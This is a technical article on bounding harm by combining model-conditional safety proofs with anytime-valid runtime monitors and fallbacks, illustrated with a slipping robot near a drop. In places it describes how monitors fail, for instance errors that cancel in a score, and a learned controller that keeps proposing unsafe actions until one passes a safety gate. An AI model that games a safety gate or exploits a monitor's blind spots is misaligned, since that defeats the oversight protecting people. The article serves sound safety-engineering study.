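# Combining safety proofs about a world model with runtime tests of that model

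## Proofs about a model and tests of the model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. For a robot, an aircraft or an AI agent, the requirement usually concerns events outside the software, such as a collision, so the proof needs a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. This description is called the *world model*. The proof applies to the real environment only if the world model is accurate, which is an empirical question that no proof can settle. However, a second program can run alongside the system, compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and hand control to a simpler, safer system when they disagree. It is not obvious whether combining a proof with such a program bounds the probability of harm even when the model is wrong.

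### A proof about thirteen cells

A common kind of world model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. The reward function is not needed when the question is only whether something bad happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state and every event has a definite probability.

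*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to work by hand. An agent stands on a row of numbered cells and tries to move left or right. With probability 0.75 it reaches the cell it aimed for, and otherwise it slips one cell the other way. Here the agent is a robot, and we add a hazard that the paper's example lacks. There are thirteen cells, and the robot starts in the middle, on cell 7. Cell 1 is a charging dock, where the run ends safely, and cell 13 is a drop. The robot's policy is to always try to move left. The safety property is that the robot never reaches cell 13.

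Write V(x) for the probability of going over the drop from cell x. Then V(1) = 0, V(13) = 1, and in between

V(x) = 0.75 · V(x−1) + 0.25 · V(x+1).

The equation implies that each increase of V from one cell to the next is three times the previous increase, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. Summing the increases gives V(7) = (3⁶ − 1)/(3¹² − 1) = 1/730, or about 0.14%. This is a complete *model-conditional proof* that the probability of harm is at most ε = 0.0014 if the environment behaves as the world model predicts. Programs called model checkers automate such calculations for far larger chains.

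In the real environment of Kurečka and colleagues, a wind shifts 0.2 of probability towards the right-hand neighbour, so an attempt to move left succeeds with probability 0.55 instead of 0.75. For a success probability p, the same calculation gives a harm probability of 1/(1 + (p/(1−p))⁶). At p = 0.55 that is 23%, more than 160 times the proved bound. The algebra is correct, but it assumes p = 0.75, and when that is false the proof implies nothing about the real robot's risk. A wind from the other side would instead have made the drop less likely than the proved bound. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) write in *Alignment Monitoring* that verification results are "only as good as the models themselves". Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, take it as given that any model of physics deviates from reality, and that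 sensors and actuators add errors of their own.

An obvious repair is to use a *robust model*, which gives, for each situation, a set of admissible probability distributions over what comes next instead of a single one. The verifier must then prove its bound against the worst distribution in the set. Suilen and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which an adversary, by convention called "nature", picks the probabilities from the set. Kurečka and colleagues widen 0.75 to the band from 0.65 to 0.85 and let the environment use a different admissible value at every step. For the robot, the worst case is 0.65 throughout, which raises the bound from 0.14% to 2.4%. Using a set is necessary when the probabilities are estimated from finite data, because a single estimate is almost certain to be slightly off. The bound is still guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie in the set,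 though this is easier to satisfy than matching a single number. Here 0.55 lies outside the band, and the true 23% is about ten times the robust bound.

### Alarm and fallback

A *monitor* is a procedure that reads the observations during operation and, after any of them, may raise an alarm against an assumption, here that the model is right. A robust model is right if, after every history, the true distribution of the next observation lies in the admissible set. After an alarm, the *fallback* takes over, which is a simpler controller or a safe action. The robot's fallback might be to lock its wheels, which helps only if the wind cannot push it while they are locked.

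Mitsch and Platzer stress that timing matters more in the physical world than in pure software, because nobody can reverse time and try something else. A monitor that checked whether a self-driving car was still a foot away from the next one would raise its alarm too late to prevent a crash, so it has to check the stopping distance instead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback preserves safety when the monitor catches a bad control decision before it reaches the actuators. If the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only from the effects, and in their theorem for that case, the fallback takes over where the violation began.

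A monitor can raise a *false alarm* when the model is right (a type I error), or it can make a *missed detection* (a type II error), which means that the model is wrong and no alarm comes by the deadline, the last moment at which it would be useful. Suppose an engineer tests the plain model by logging 100 attempts to move left and rejects the model if 67 or fewer succeed. If the model is right and the true probability of success is 0.75, she wrongly rejects it in just under 5% of such tests, a rate she can calculate beforehand from the model alone. She can't do the same for missed detections, because their rate depends on the true probability when the model is wrong. If the wind is at full strength and the true probability is 0.55, she misses the error less than 1% of the time. If the wind is light and the true probability is 0.70, she misses it about seven times in ten, although the robot's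 risk of going over the drop is then four and a half times the proved bound.

### Looking after every step

The engineer's 5% false-alarm rate holds for a single check of the data after 100 moves. A monitor checks after every move, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) reports that repeating a 5% test on accumulating data gives an overall false-positive rate of 8% after two checks, 14% after five, 19% after ten, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand. The rate approaches 100% as the checks continue. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that in online experiments, anyone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually. Dividing the 5% among the checks works when there are only a few, but in a run with no fixed end the thresholds must keep getting stricter.

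A monitor needs an *anytime-valid* test, whose error bound holds however long the monitoring lasts and whenever it stops. The test's *false-alarm level* α is an upper bound on the probability that, if the model is right, the test raises an alarm at any point in the run.

The usual tool for this can be pictured as a wager. Somebody who doubts the model starts with one unit of money and, before each move, bets on the outcome at the odds the model implies. Against the plain model of the robot, she could take a bet that doubles her stake when the robot slips and pays back two thirds of it when the move succeeds. If the model is right, she gains nothing on average, because the average return is 0.25 · 2 + 0.75 · ⅔ = 1. In the wind, the robot slips with probability 0.45 and the average return is about 1.27, so her money tends to grow. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics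 and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call the record of her wealth a *test supermartingale*, which is a non-negative quantity W that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average, given everything observed so far, while the hypothesis under test is true. For a robust model, the bet must be unprofitable on average under every admissible distribution. The doubling bet fails this requirement because it returns 1.13 on average at a slip probability of 0.35, which the band allows.

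Large wealth is therefore evidence against the model, and *Ville's inequality*, published by Jean Ville in 1939, quantifies that evidence. It states that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. A monitor that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole run. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the inequality with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of *ever* doubling one's money is at most one half.

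The proof is short, and *SCARCE* (2026) presents it in nearly this form. Assume the model is right, and let N be any finite horizon.

1. Let the bettor stop for good the first time her wealth reaches 1/α. A bettor who has stopped neither gains nor loses, so her wealth under this rule is still a test supermartingale, and its expected value at time N is at most 1.
2. If she reached the threshold by time N, her wealth at N is at least 1/α. If she did not, it is at least 0.
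3. Hence 1 ≥ (expected wealth at N) ≥ (1/α) · P(threshold reached by N), and so P(threshold reached by N) ≤ α.

The horizon N does not appear in the bound. It can grow without limit, and the bound then covers the unlimited run.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 survey experiments in which the true effect was zero and tested the data continuously. Conventional tests had a false positive rate far above the nominal 5%, while the anytime-valid procedure's rate stayed below 5%.

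### What "unconditional" would mean

A bound on the probability of harm for the deployed system as a whole, with proof, monitor and fallback included, is an *end-to-end guarantee*. It is *unconditional* if it holds whichever environment is the true one. Written out, with P_E for probabilities in environment E:

- model-conditional: P_M(harm) ≤ ε for the world model M, or for every environment that a robust model admits;
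- unconditional: P_E(harm) ≤ η for every environment E, with one and the same number η.

The standard is that a safety requirement must hold in every possible world, with no world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) place this at the top of their scale of world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They think it might be usable for a component such as a sensor, but rule it out for social phenomena. An average of harm over environments, weighted by how plausible somebody finds them, would not meet the standard, because it can be small while the harm in the actual environment is large. A bound over a wide class of environments would not meet it either, because the bound is guaranteed only if the actual environment is in that class.

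Taken literally, this standard is extremely hard to meet. In one possible environment, the robot's first move carries it over the drop, and the monitor observes nothing that could warn it before the accident. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on monitoring in general: without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can measure how well the model has predicted so far but can infer little about how well it will predict overall.

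The proof shows that harm is rare if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether the model is right. The monitor's error level α, say 5%, is the probability of an alarm *when the model is right*. It is easy to mistake α for the probability that the model is wrong and the monitor has missed it, and so to add it to ε. But ε and α both apply only if the model is right, and so does their sum. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm level of zero, the best possible, yet the robot in the wind still goes over the drop 23% of the time with that monitor on board.

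Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if there is reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 1 in 10,000 and a thousand steps, that is about 90%. Using this bound requires knowing δ, and a false-alarm level is not a substitute for it. For the robot, we would need a bound on the probability that, in an environment where the model is wrong, it reaches cell 13 before the fallback can stop it, and neither ε nor α provides one.

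## Adding up the ways the combined system can fail

A monitor needs time to gather evidence, so the robot's line is longer from here on. The robot starts ten cells to the left of the drop, the charging dock is gone, and the line continues to the left without end. The policy and the world model are the same as before, with a success probability of 0.75 for each move to the left. Harm means reaching the drop at any time.

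Let r be the probability that the robot ever gets one cell to the right of where it now stands. Either it slips right at once, with probability 0.25, or it moves left and then has two cells to gain, which it manages with probability r². So r = 0.25 + 0.75r². The solutions are 1/3 and 1, and 1/3 is the one that applies, because the robot drifts left. To reach the drop it has to gain a cell ten times over, which gives

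ε = (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000017.

Wind lowers the 0.75 to 0.55. The same calculation then gives r = 0.45/0.55, so the true probability of harm is r¹⁰, or about 0.134. That is almost 8,000 times the proved figure, whereas the same wind raised the risk by a factor of about 160 on the thirteen-cell line. The greater distance makes the proved risk much smaller but also makes the proof much more sensitive to an error in the 0.75.

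### Splitting a risk by whether the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss the same difficulty in scientific reports on catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors may have made a mistake, so what they have really estimated is the probability of the catastrophe *given that their argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

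P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

The report provides only P(X | A). Suppose its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second part of the sum is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

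The second part dominates only when the first is tiny. Ord and colleagues point out that adding 0.001 percentage points hardly matters to a risk of 10% but doubles a risk of 0.001%. The robot's ε is small enough for such a correction to matter. If the chance of wind is 1%, the overall risk is 0.99 · 0.000017 + 0.01 · 0.134, or about 0.00136, which is eighty times ε. Nearly all of this risk comes from the wind, so a proof with an ε a thousand times smaller would leave the total practically unchanged. The wind contributes more than the proved risk once its chance exceeds about one in 8,000.

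Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top tier, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. One of their examples is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven. An analysis behind that report put the risk of destroying the Earth through an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Correcting the flaw lowered the risk estimate, though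 nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

Ord and colleagues grant that, for ordinary estimates, a flaw may just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, and practically any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this argument in a legal setting, against a physicist's spoken estimate that the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

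Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors of calculation, of model and of theory. Formal verification mainly guards against errors of calculation, so it can miss serious errors in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. Checking their calculations more carefully would not have revealed the omission, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

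### Deriving the error sum

For the robot, A is the statement that the world model is right. Ord and colleagues call P(X | not A) the hardest of the quantities to estimate, and it is the one that a monitor with a fallback might reduce. The bound below follows from elementary probability and is not taken from the literature. It uses only the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

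Suppose first that the model is right for the whole run. Harm can then come about in two ways:

1. The policy causes it before any alarm. Until an alarm, the robot does exactly what it would have done without a monitor, so the probability is at most ε.
2. The monitor raises a false alarm and the fallback fails. If β bounds the probability of harm once the fallback has taken over, this has probability at most αβ.

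So P(harm) ≤ ε + αβ.

Now suppose that the model stops being accurate at some moment, which may be the very first step. Pick a number of steps d as the deadline for an alarm. Harm requires at least one of four events:

1. The policy causes harm while the model is still accurate, which has probability at most ε.
2. Harm comes within d steps of the model's failure and before an alarm. Call the probability of this h(d).
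3. No alarm has come d steps after the failure. Call the probability of this m(d).
4. An alarm has come by then, and the fallback fails. This has probability at most β, and it includes false alarms from before the model failed.

So P(harm) ≤ ε + h(d) + m(d) + β.

The third event counts every missed detection as an accident, although the robot may drift to safety, so with a slow monitor the bound can exceed 0.134, the windy robot's risk with no monitor. We can choose any deadline d. A later deadline lowers m(d) but raises h(d), and their smallest possible sum depends on how fast evidence accumulates compared with how fast the robot can reach the drop.

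It remains to combine the two cases. Let p be the probability that the model fails. Any bounds on h(d) and m(d) hold only for failures that somebody has analysed, say a steady wind of at least a certain strength, so let ρ be the probability of a failure outside that class. Nothing limits the harm there, and ρ has to enter in full:

P(harm) ≤ ε + αβ + p · [h(d) + m(d) + β] + ρ.

| Term | Bounds the probability that | Who supplies it |
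|---|---|---|
| ε | the policy causes harm while the model is accurate | the verifier, from the model |
| α | the monitor ever raises a false alarm | the monitor's designer, from the model |
| β | harm follows once the fallback has taken over | the fallback's designer, without relying on the model under test |
| h(d) | harm comes within d steps of the failure, before an alarm | whoever analyses the physical system, for stated kinds of failure |
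| m(d) | no alarm has come by then | whoever analyses the monitor, for stated kinds of failure |
| p | the model fails | somebody's judgement, or a track record |
| ρ | the model fails in a way that nobody analysed | so far, nobody |

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 5%, β is one in a thousand, h(d) + m(d) is 3%, p is 1% and ρ is one in 10,000. For the robot, the four parts of the sum are then 0.000017, 0.00005, 0.00031 and 0.0001, which add up to about 0.00048. The first part, which comes from the proof, is less than 4% of the total.

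The sum contains two kinds of probability. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) distinguishes "uncertainty in the world", such as how a coin will land, from "uncertainty about the world", such as whether the coin is fair. The terms ε, α, β, h(d) and m(d) are of the first kind, because one could in principle check them by running the robot many times in a given environment. The terms p and ρ are usually of the second kind. Weighting by p therefore gives an average over environments, not an unconditional guarantee. If the robot is actually in the wind, the bound of the second case applies without the weighting by p.

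### The fallback and its β

β needs to be justified even when the fallback is simple, because a simple fallback can be unsafe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose camera system becomes unreliable. The obvious fallback is to land, but a drone that lands wherever it is may come down in trees or on a road. The paper therefore defines a *recovery set*, a set of states in which a simple recovery policy keeps the system safe indefinitely (for the drone, being on the ground and at rest). The drone flies only where its controller still has a plan for reaching that set, so the paper does not have to assume that a safe fallback always exists. The plan uses only measurements that the paper assumes stay accurate when the camera system fails.

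The sum depends on that last condition because the same β appears in both cases, so it has to hold in wind as well as in still air. If the engineer's proof that locked wheels hold the robot assumes there is no wind, then β is also conditional on the model and fails when ε does.

β must also hold *given* that an alarm has come. An unusual number of slips to the right triggers the robot's alarm, and these slips also carry it towards the drop, so the fallback tends to take over in worse positions than average. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply α by the fallback's average failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby describe the same mistake in software with two redundant channels. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, it is wrong to claim that both fail on only one in a million, because a demand on which one channel fails is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail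 too.

The main system can create a similar dependence through its own choices. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that tests each action proposed by a learned controller and lets an unsafe one through with probability 5%. If the controller keeps proposing different unsafe actions until one passes, and the tests are independent, the probability that one gets through is 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. The miss rate per decision therefore can't by itself serve as m(d) for the whole system.

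### Published sums of the same kind

Aircraft engineers have long done this sort of accounting for hardware. Hu and Seiler, in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, analyse a flight-control system with a primary sensor, a backup sensor and a program that switches to the backup when it detects a fault. The system fails if it delivers bad data for a set number of consecutive samples. In their example this is 20 samples, or a fifth of a second. Write q for the probability that a given sensor fails within an hour, D for the probability that the program detects a failure by the deadline, and F for the probability of a false alarm within the hour. Their approximate result for small probabilities is

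P(system failure) ≈ q(1 − D) + Dq² + Fq(1 − q).

The first part is a missed detection. In the second, the program detects the fault but the backup also fails, and in the third, a false alarm hands control to a backup that fails. Here q replaces both p and β because the two sensors are equally reliable. With q at one in a thousand, a 5% rate of missed detections and a 5% rate of false alarms each add about 0.00005. For the robot, the two errors have different weights because p multiplies the missed-detection rate m(d) and β multiplies the false-alarm rate α.

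Hu and Seiler can calculate a number because engineers know from field data how long sensors last. They also assume that the two sensors differ enough to fail independently. Nobody has comparable data on how long a modeling assumption holds, such as the assumption that a robot slips on a quarter of its moves.

Wan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a gate in front of any controller, such as a language model that plans actions. The gate approves a set of actions at each step, and a certified fallback takes over if the controller picks anything else. A safety violation can then happen only if some approved set contained an unsafe action or the safety argument made at design time fails. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of the gate's error probabilities over all steps, plus a residual risk η for the design-time argument. The bound holds even if the controller is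 hostile. However, it has no separate term for the risk that the model of the environment is wrong. That risk has to be included in η, and the theorem assumes a value for η rather than deriving one.

*AI Harness* (2026), which concerns agents built on foundation models, gives a similar union bound with a warning that also applies to ρ. If the designers left a type of failure out of their description of what can happen, *AI Harness* calls it "a specification failure until a stochastic model is supplied", rather than an event that enters the sum with some small known probability. Including ρ in the formula keeps the inequality true but gives no reason to believe that ρ is small.

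### Why β multiplies α

A false alarm causes harm only if the fallback it triggers then fails. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) notes that a neural-network monitor that warns on every input keeps the system safe but makes it perform badly. For example, a robot that locks its wheels before its first move has a false-alarm rate of 100%, and its probability of harm is at most β.

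So false alarms mainly cause lost work, which the error sum does not measure. They also matter for safety when ε is very small. With α at 5%, a fallback that fails in one out of 3,000 takeovers adds as much to the robot's risk as all of ε. But as long as the fallback is good, an engineer who cares only about safety should accept a fairly large α, because a monitor that alarms on weaker evidence also alarms sooner when the model is wrong.

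### What the absence of an alarm means

If the robot has run for a long time without an alarm, the probability that the model is right depends on p and the rate of missed detections as well as the monitor's false-alarm level α. Since α is defined on the assumption that the model is right, an α of 5% does not imply that the model is right with probability 95%, though this is a very common conclusion.

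The miss rate can vary a great deal at the same false-alarm level α. Kurečka and colleagues ran three monitors, all with α = 5%, on about 210,000 simulated runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. The three missed 5.0%, 15.8% and 21.5% of these runs. All three stayed within the false-alarm level when the model was right, so α alone was no basis for choosing between them.

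Suppose 1,000 robots each have their own world model, and 100 of those models are wrong. Of the 900 robots with a correct model, 5% (45) get a false alarm and the other 855 get no alarm. If the monitor misses 21.5% of the wrong models, another 21 or 22 robots get no alarm, so 97.5% of the robots without an alarm have a correct model. That share rises to 99.4% if the monitor misses only 5% of the wrong models. It falls to 81.5% if the monitor misses 21.5% but half of all the models are wrong. If the monitor can never raise an alarm, the share is the same as among all the robots.

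This misreading can lead to bad design. An engineer who wants to be "99.9% sure" of her model might lower α from 5% to 0.1%. The bettor who tests the model must then reach a wealth of 1,000 instead of 20 before the alarm sounds, which takes 2.3 times as long if her wealth grows at a steady percentage rate in the wind. With the invented β of one in a thousand, the change lowers the term αβ by only 0.000049. Meanwhile, the robot spends more than twice as long in the wind, still trying to move left, before the fallback takes over.

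## Testing the model by betting against its predictions

The designer of a monitor can choose any false-alarm level α. When the model is wrong, how soon the alarm comes depends on how fast the bettor's wealth grows, which depends on the bets placed. Good bets are hard to choose because a robust model admits many distributions at once and nobody knows beforehand how the model is wrong.

### From a single bet to an alarm

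The betting monitors of Kurečka and colleagues follow the scheme already described, in which the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and the monitor raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α. Before each observation, the bettor assigns every possible outcome a nonnegative payoff, the factor by which that outcome will multiply her wealth. A bet is *fair* if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution that the robust model admits.

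In the worked example, the agent always tries to move right and the wind pushes the same way, so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95. The robust model admits only success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. The bettor chooses a payoff of 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. Among the probabilities the model admits, 0.85 gives her the highest expected payoff, which is 0.85 · 1.1 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.995. This is below 1, so the bet is fair.

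Since the payoffs multiply, her long-run growth depends on the average *logarithm* of the payoff. In the wind, that average is 0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4, or about 0.045 per step. At α = 5% she needs a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 67 steps.

A bet that is profitable on average can still be useless as a test. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip. In the wind its expected value is 1.12, but the first slip takes all the bettor's wealth, after which she can never raise an alarm.

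If she knew the true probabilities, she could work out the fastest-growing bet. She would find the admissible distribution closest to the true one and set the payoff for each outcome to its true probability divided by its probability under that distribution. She would measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is also the growth rate of the resulting bet. When our robot moves left in the wind, it slips with probability 0.45, while the closest admissible value is 0.35. The best payoffs are therefore 0.45/0.35 ≈ 1.29 for a slip and 0.55/0.65 ≈ 0.85 for a success. Her wealth then grows at a rate of only 0.021 per move, and the alarm takes about 141 moves. In a lighter wind, where the success probability is 0.60, halfway between 0.55 and the edge of the band at 0.65, the alarm takes about 560 moves.

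### Why the monitor tests a band

The best bettor would need only about 32 moves in the same wind against the plain model, which uses the single value 0.75. But an estimate from finite data is almost never exact. If the true success probability is 0.74, the robot's risk of ever reaching the drop ten cells away is 0.000029 instead of the proved 0.000017, an increase few people would consider urgent. Yet a bettor who knew about the 0.74 would reach a wealth of 20 after about 11,000 moves. Kurečka and colleagues call such monitoring uninformative because one is nearly certain beforehand that an alarm should come, so the engineer learns little more from it than that the robot has been running for a long time.

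A robust model avoids this, but it makes the monitor slower and the proof weaker. With the band from 0.65 to 0.85, the monitor needs 141 moves instead of 32, and the bound on the robot's risk rises from 0.000017 to about 0.002. So the engineer can't simply widen the band until she feels sure that it contains the true value. The model would almost certainly be right, but the proof would guarantee very little and the monitor would detect only gross errors.

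### No valid monitor beats every bettor

One might suspect that some cleverer procedure, not based on betting, could detect a wrong model sooner. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a large class of robust models. The set of admissible distributions after each history must be a polytope, which means that it consists of all the mixtures of finitely many distributions. Bands such as 0.65 to 0.85 satisfy this. For any monitor with false-alarm level α, there is then a betting monitor with the same α that raises its alarm no later on any run that the model allows. (If something happens that the model rules out altogether, the bettor can raise the alarm at once.)

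They derive the theorem from general results on sequential testing, but a shorter argument shows why it is true. Take any monitor with false-alarm level α. After each observation, calculate the highest probability, over all environments that the model admits, that this monitor will ever raise an alarm, and divide it by α. The result is at most 1 at the start, because the monitor keeps to its false-alarm level, and it is 1/α once the monitor has raised an alarm. In between, it cannot grow on average in any admissible environment, because the calculation already uses the environment most likely to lead to an alarm. It is therefore the wealth of a bettor who places only fair bets. (If it starts below 1, she keeps the remainder in her pocket.)

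The argument relies on the environment being able to use any admissible distribution at each step, regardless of which ones it used before. For hypotheses that don't allow this, sometimes no test supermartingale can detect the error, although a different valid test can.

The theorem guarantees that a good betting strategy exists, but the bettor still has to find one. She doesn't know the wind, so she must learn from the run where the model is wrong.

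### Learning every transition separately

The most direct approach is to estimate the true probabilities as the run proceeds. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) does this for a single known Markov chain. Before each move, the bettor uses the earlier moves to estimate the probability of each possible next state. Her payoff for a state is her estimate divided by the model's probability. If the robot has slipped from its present cell on 40% of past attempts, her payoff is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 if it slips again and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 if it succeeds.

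If the model is right, each next state adds its model probability times its payoff to the bettor's expected return. That product equals her estimate for the state. Her estimates add up to 1, so her expected return is 1 and the bet is fair, however bad the estimates are. A poor estimator delays the alarm but cannot raise the false-alarm probability above α.

To bound the delay, Fields and colleagues further assume that the cumulative loss from using estimates instead of the true probabilities grows only logarithmically, and that the true probabilities never exceed the model's by more than some fixed factor. The true chain must also be *ergodic*, meaning that it keeps returning to every state and the visit frequencies settle down. Under these conditions, the expected time to the alarm is at most of the order of log(1/(αD))/D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the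 modelled transition probabilities, averaged over states in proportion to how often the true chain visits them.

Our robot on the endless line does not satisfy the last assumption. In the wind, it visits each cell about ten times on average and then never returns, so her estimates for single cells stay rough no matter how long the run lasts.

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extend the approach from one chain to a set of chains. Their hypothesis is that one fixed transition matrix from the set governs the entire run. This is narrower than a robust model as Kurečka and colleagues define it, where the probabilities may change at every step. The test counts the observed transitions, finds the matrix in the set that fits them best, and raises the alarm if even that matrix fits badly enough. The set can also express a structural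 assumption. In one experiment, they tested whether the dynamics of Mountain Car, a standard simulated control task, are linear in a given list of features. The evidence against this assumption grew steadily, and fastest for the shortest list.

They prove that their test is *asymptotically optimal*: as α goes to zero, its expected alarm time divided by log(1/α) becomes as small as that of any valid test. This can mean very little at practical values of α. The test requires evidence beyond log(1/α) to allow for the many probabilities it estimates, and the extra amount depends on the number of states and visits. With thirteen cells and a hundred visits to each, the formula gives an extra 504, whereas log(1/α) is 3 at α = 5% and would reach 504 only at an α of about 10⁻²¹⁹. If our robot visited all thirteen cells equally often and always tried to move left, the test would need roughly 50,000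 moves to detect the wind, while the best bettor needs 141.

### Scoring the predictions

The wind is the same in every cell, so relearning it in each one is wasteful. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by reducing each prediction and its outcome to a single number. One of their scoring rules is the *Brier score*, which adds up, over all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the plain model of the robot, a success scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and a slip scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. The expected score is 0.375 if the model is right and 0.575 in the wind.

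Their monitor outputs an interval for the average expected score so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value at every moment of the run. Statisticians call this a *confidence sequence*. An engineer can use it to test the plain model by raising an alarm once the interval no longer contains 0.375. According to their formula, with δ at 5%, this takes about 280 moves in the wind. The best bet against the plain model takes only 32, but the interval also gives the engineer an estimate of how badly the model predicts.

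That estimate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Even a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5, so a score of 0.575 doesn't by itself show that a model is bad. Henzinger and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares two models on the same observations. They ran it on eight benchmark Markov chains for up to 1,000 steps, with deliberately corrupted models. When they replaced each probability by its inverse, so that rare events became common, the monitor established after 29 to 52 observations on average that the true chain predicted better. When they added random noise to the probabilities, it needed 71 to 105 observations on five chains and reached no decision on the other three.

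Another variant gives some transitions more weight than others. In one example, the system stays safe with probability 0.9 under the model, but in reality it is certain to become unsafe eventually. The model omits two transitions, one harmless and one leading out of a region that the proof treats as inescapable. An unweighted score treats both omissions alike. Giving transitions out of that region twenty times the weight of the rest let the monitor distinguish the model from reality sooner, although its interval narrowed more slowly. To choose the weights, the engineer has to know which transitions matter to the proof, which suggests monitoring the proof's conditions directly.

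### Errors that cancel in the score

When the test uses a single number, errors in opposite directions can cancel. In experiments by Kurečka and colleagues, the agent on the line chooses left or right with probability one half each. The model predicts that either move succeeds with probability 0.75. When the wind blows to the right, moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. Both values lie outside the band, but their average is exactly 0.75.

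The score depends only on the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome, not on which outcome it was. Outcomes with a predicted probability of 0.25 do occur a quarter of the time, since 0.25 is the average of 0.05 and 0.45. The expected Brier score is therefore 0.375, the same as without wind. More data does not help, because the interval only narrows around that value. A bet that depends only on the scores cannot gain either.

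The error can still matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a robot with this random policy starts on the thirteen-cell line, halfway between the charging dock and the drop. Under the model, it is equally likely to end up at either. In the wind, it moves right 70% of the time and goes over the drop with probability 99.4%. Nobody would deploy such a robot, but the example shows that a model can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about where the system will end up.

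Kurečka and colleagues also tested an agent that chooses left 90% of the time. Only 59% of the moves then succeed, the errors no longer cancel, and the scoring-rule monitor does raise an alarm. So the policy partly determines which model errors a summary can reveal. A monitor that has worked well under one policy may stop detecting errors when the policy changes, even if the model and the environment stay the same.

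### Many bettors with a few parameters each

The mixture monitor of Kurečka and colleagues is a compromise between learning every transition and keeping only a score. Its designer chooses a short list of *features* of each possible next state, such as the probability that the model assigns to it and its position on the line. A parameter vector θ gives each feature a weight, and the weights determine a guess at the true distribution. For example, a positive weight on position means guessing that something pushes the robot to the right. This guess applies in every cell, so evidence from one cell helps in the others.

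The monitor then turns the guess into a fair bet. It finds the admissible distribution closest to the guess and uses the ratio of the two as the payoffs, as the bettor who knew the wind did above. If the guess lies inside the band, all the payoffs are 1 and the bettor sits out the round. A simpler method divides any set of payoffs by their highest admissible expectation, but it often forces the bettor to place losing bets when she would do better to wait. For scoring-rule monitors, the ratio method was faster than the simpler one on 77.2% of the runs and slower on 5.0%. For the mixture monitor, the choice of method made hardly any difference.

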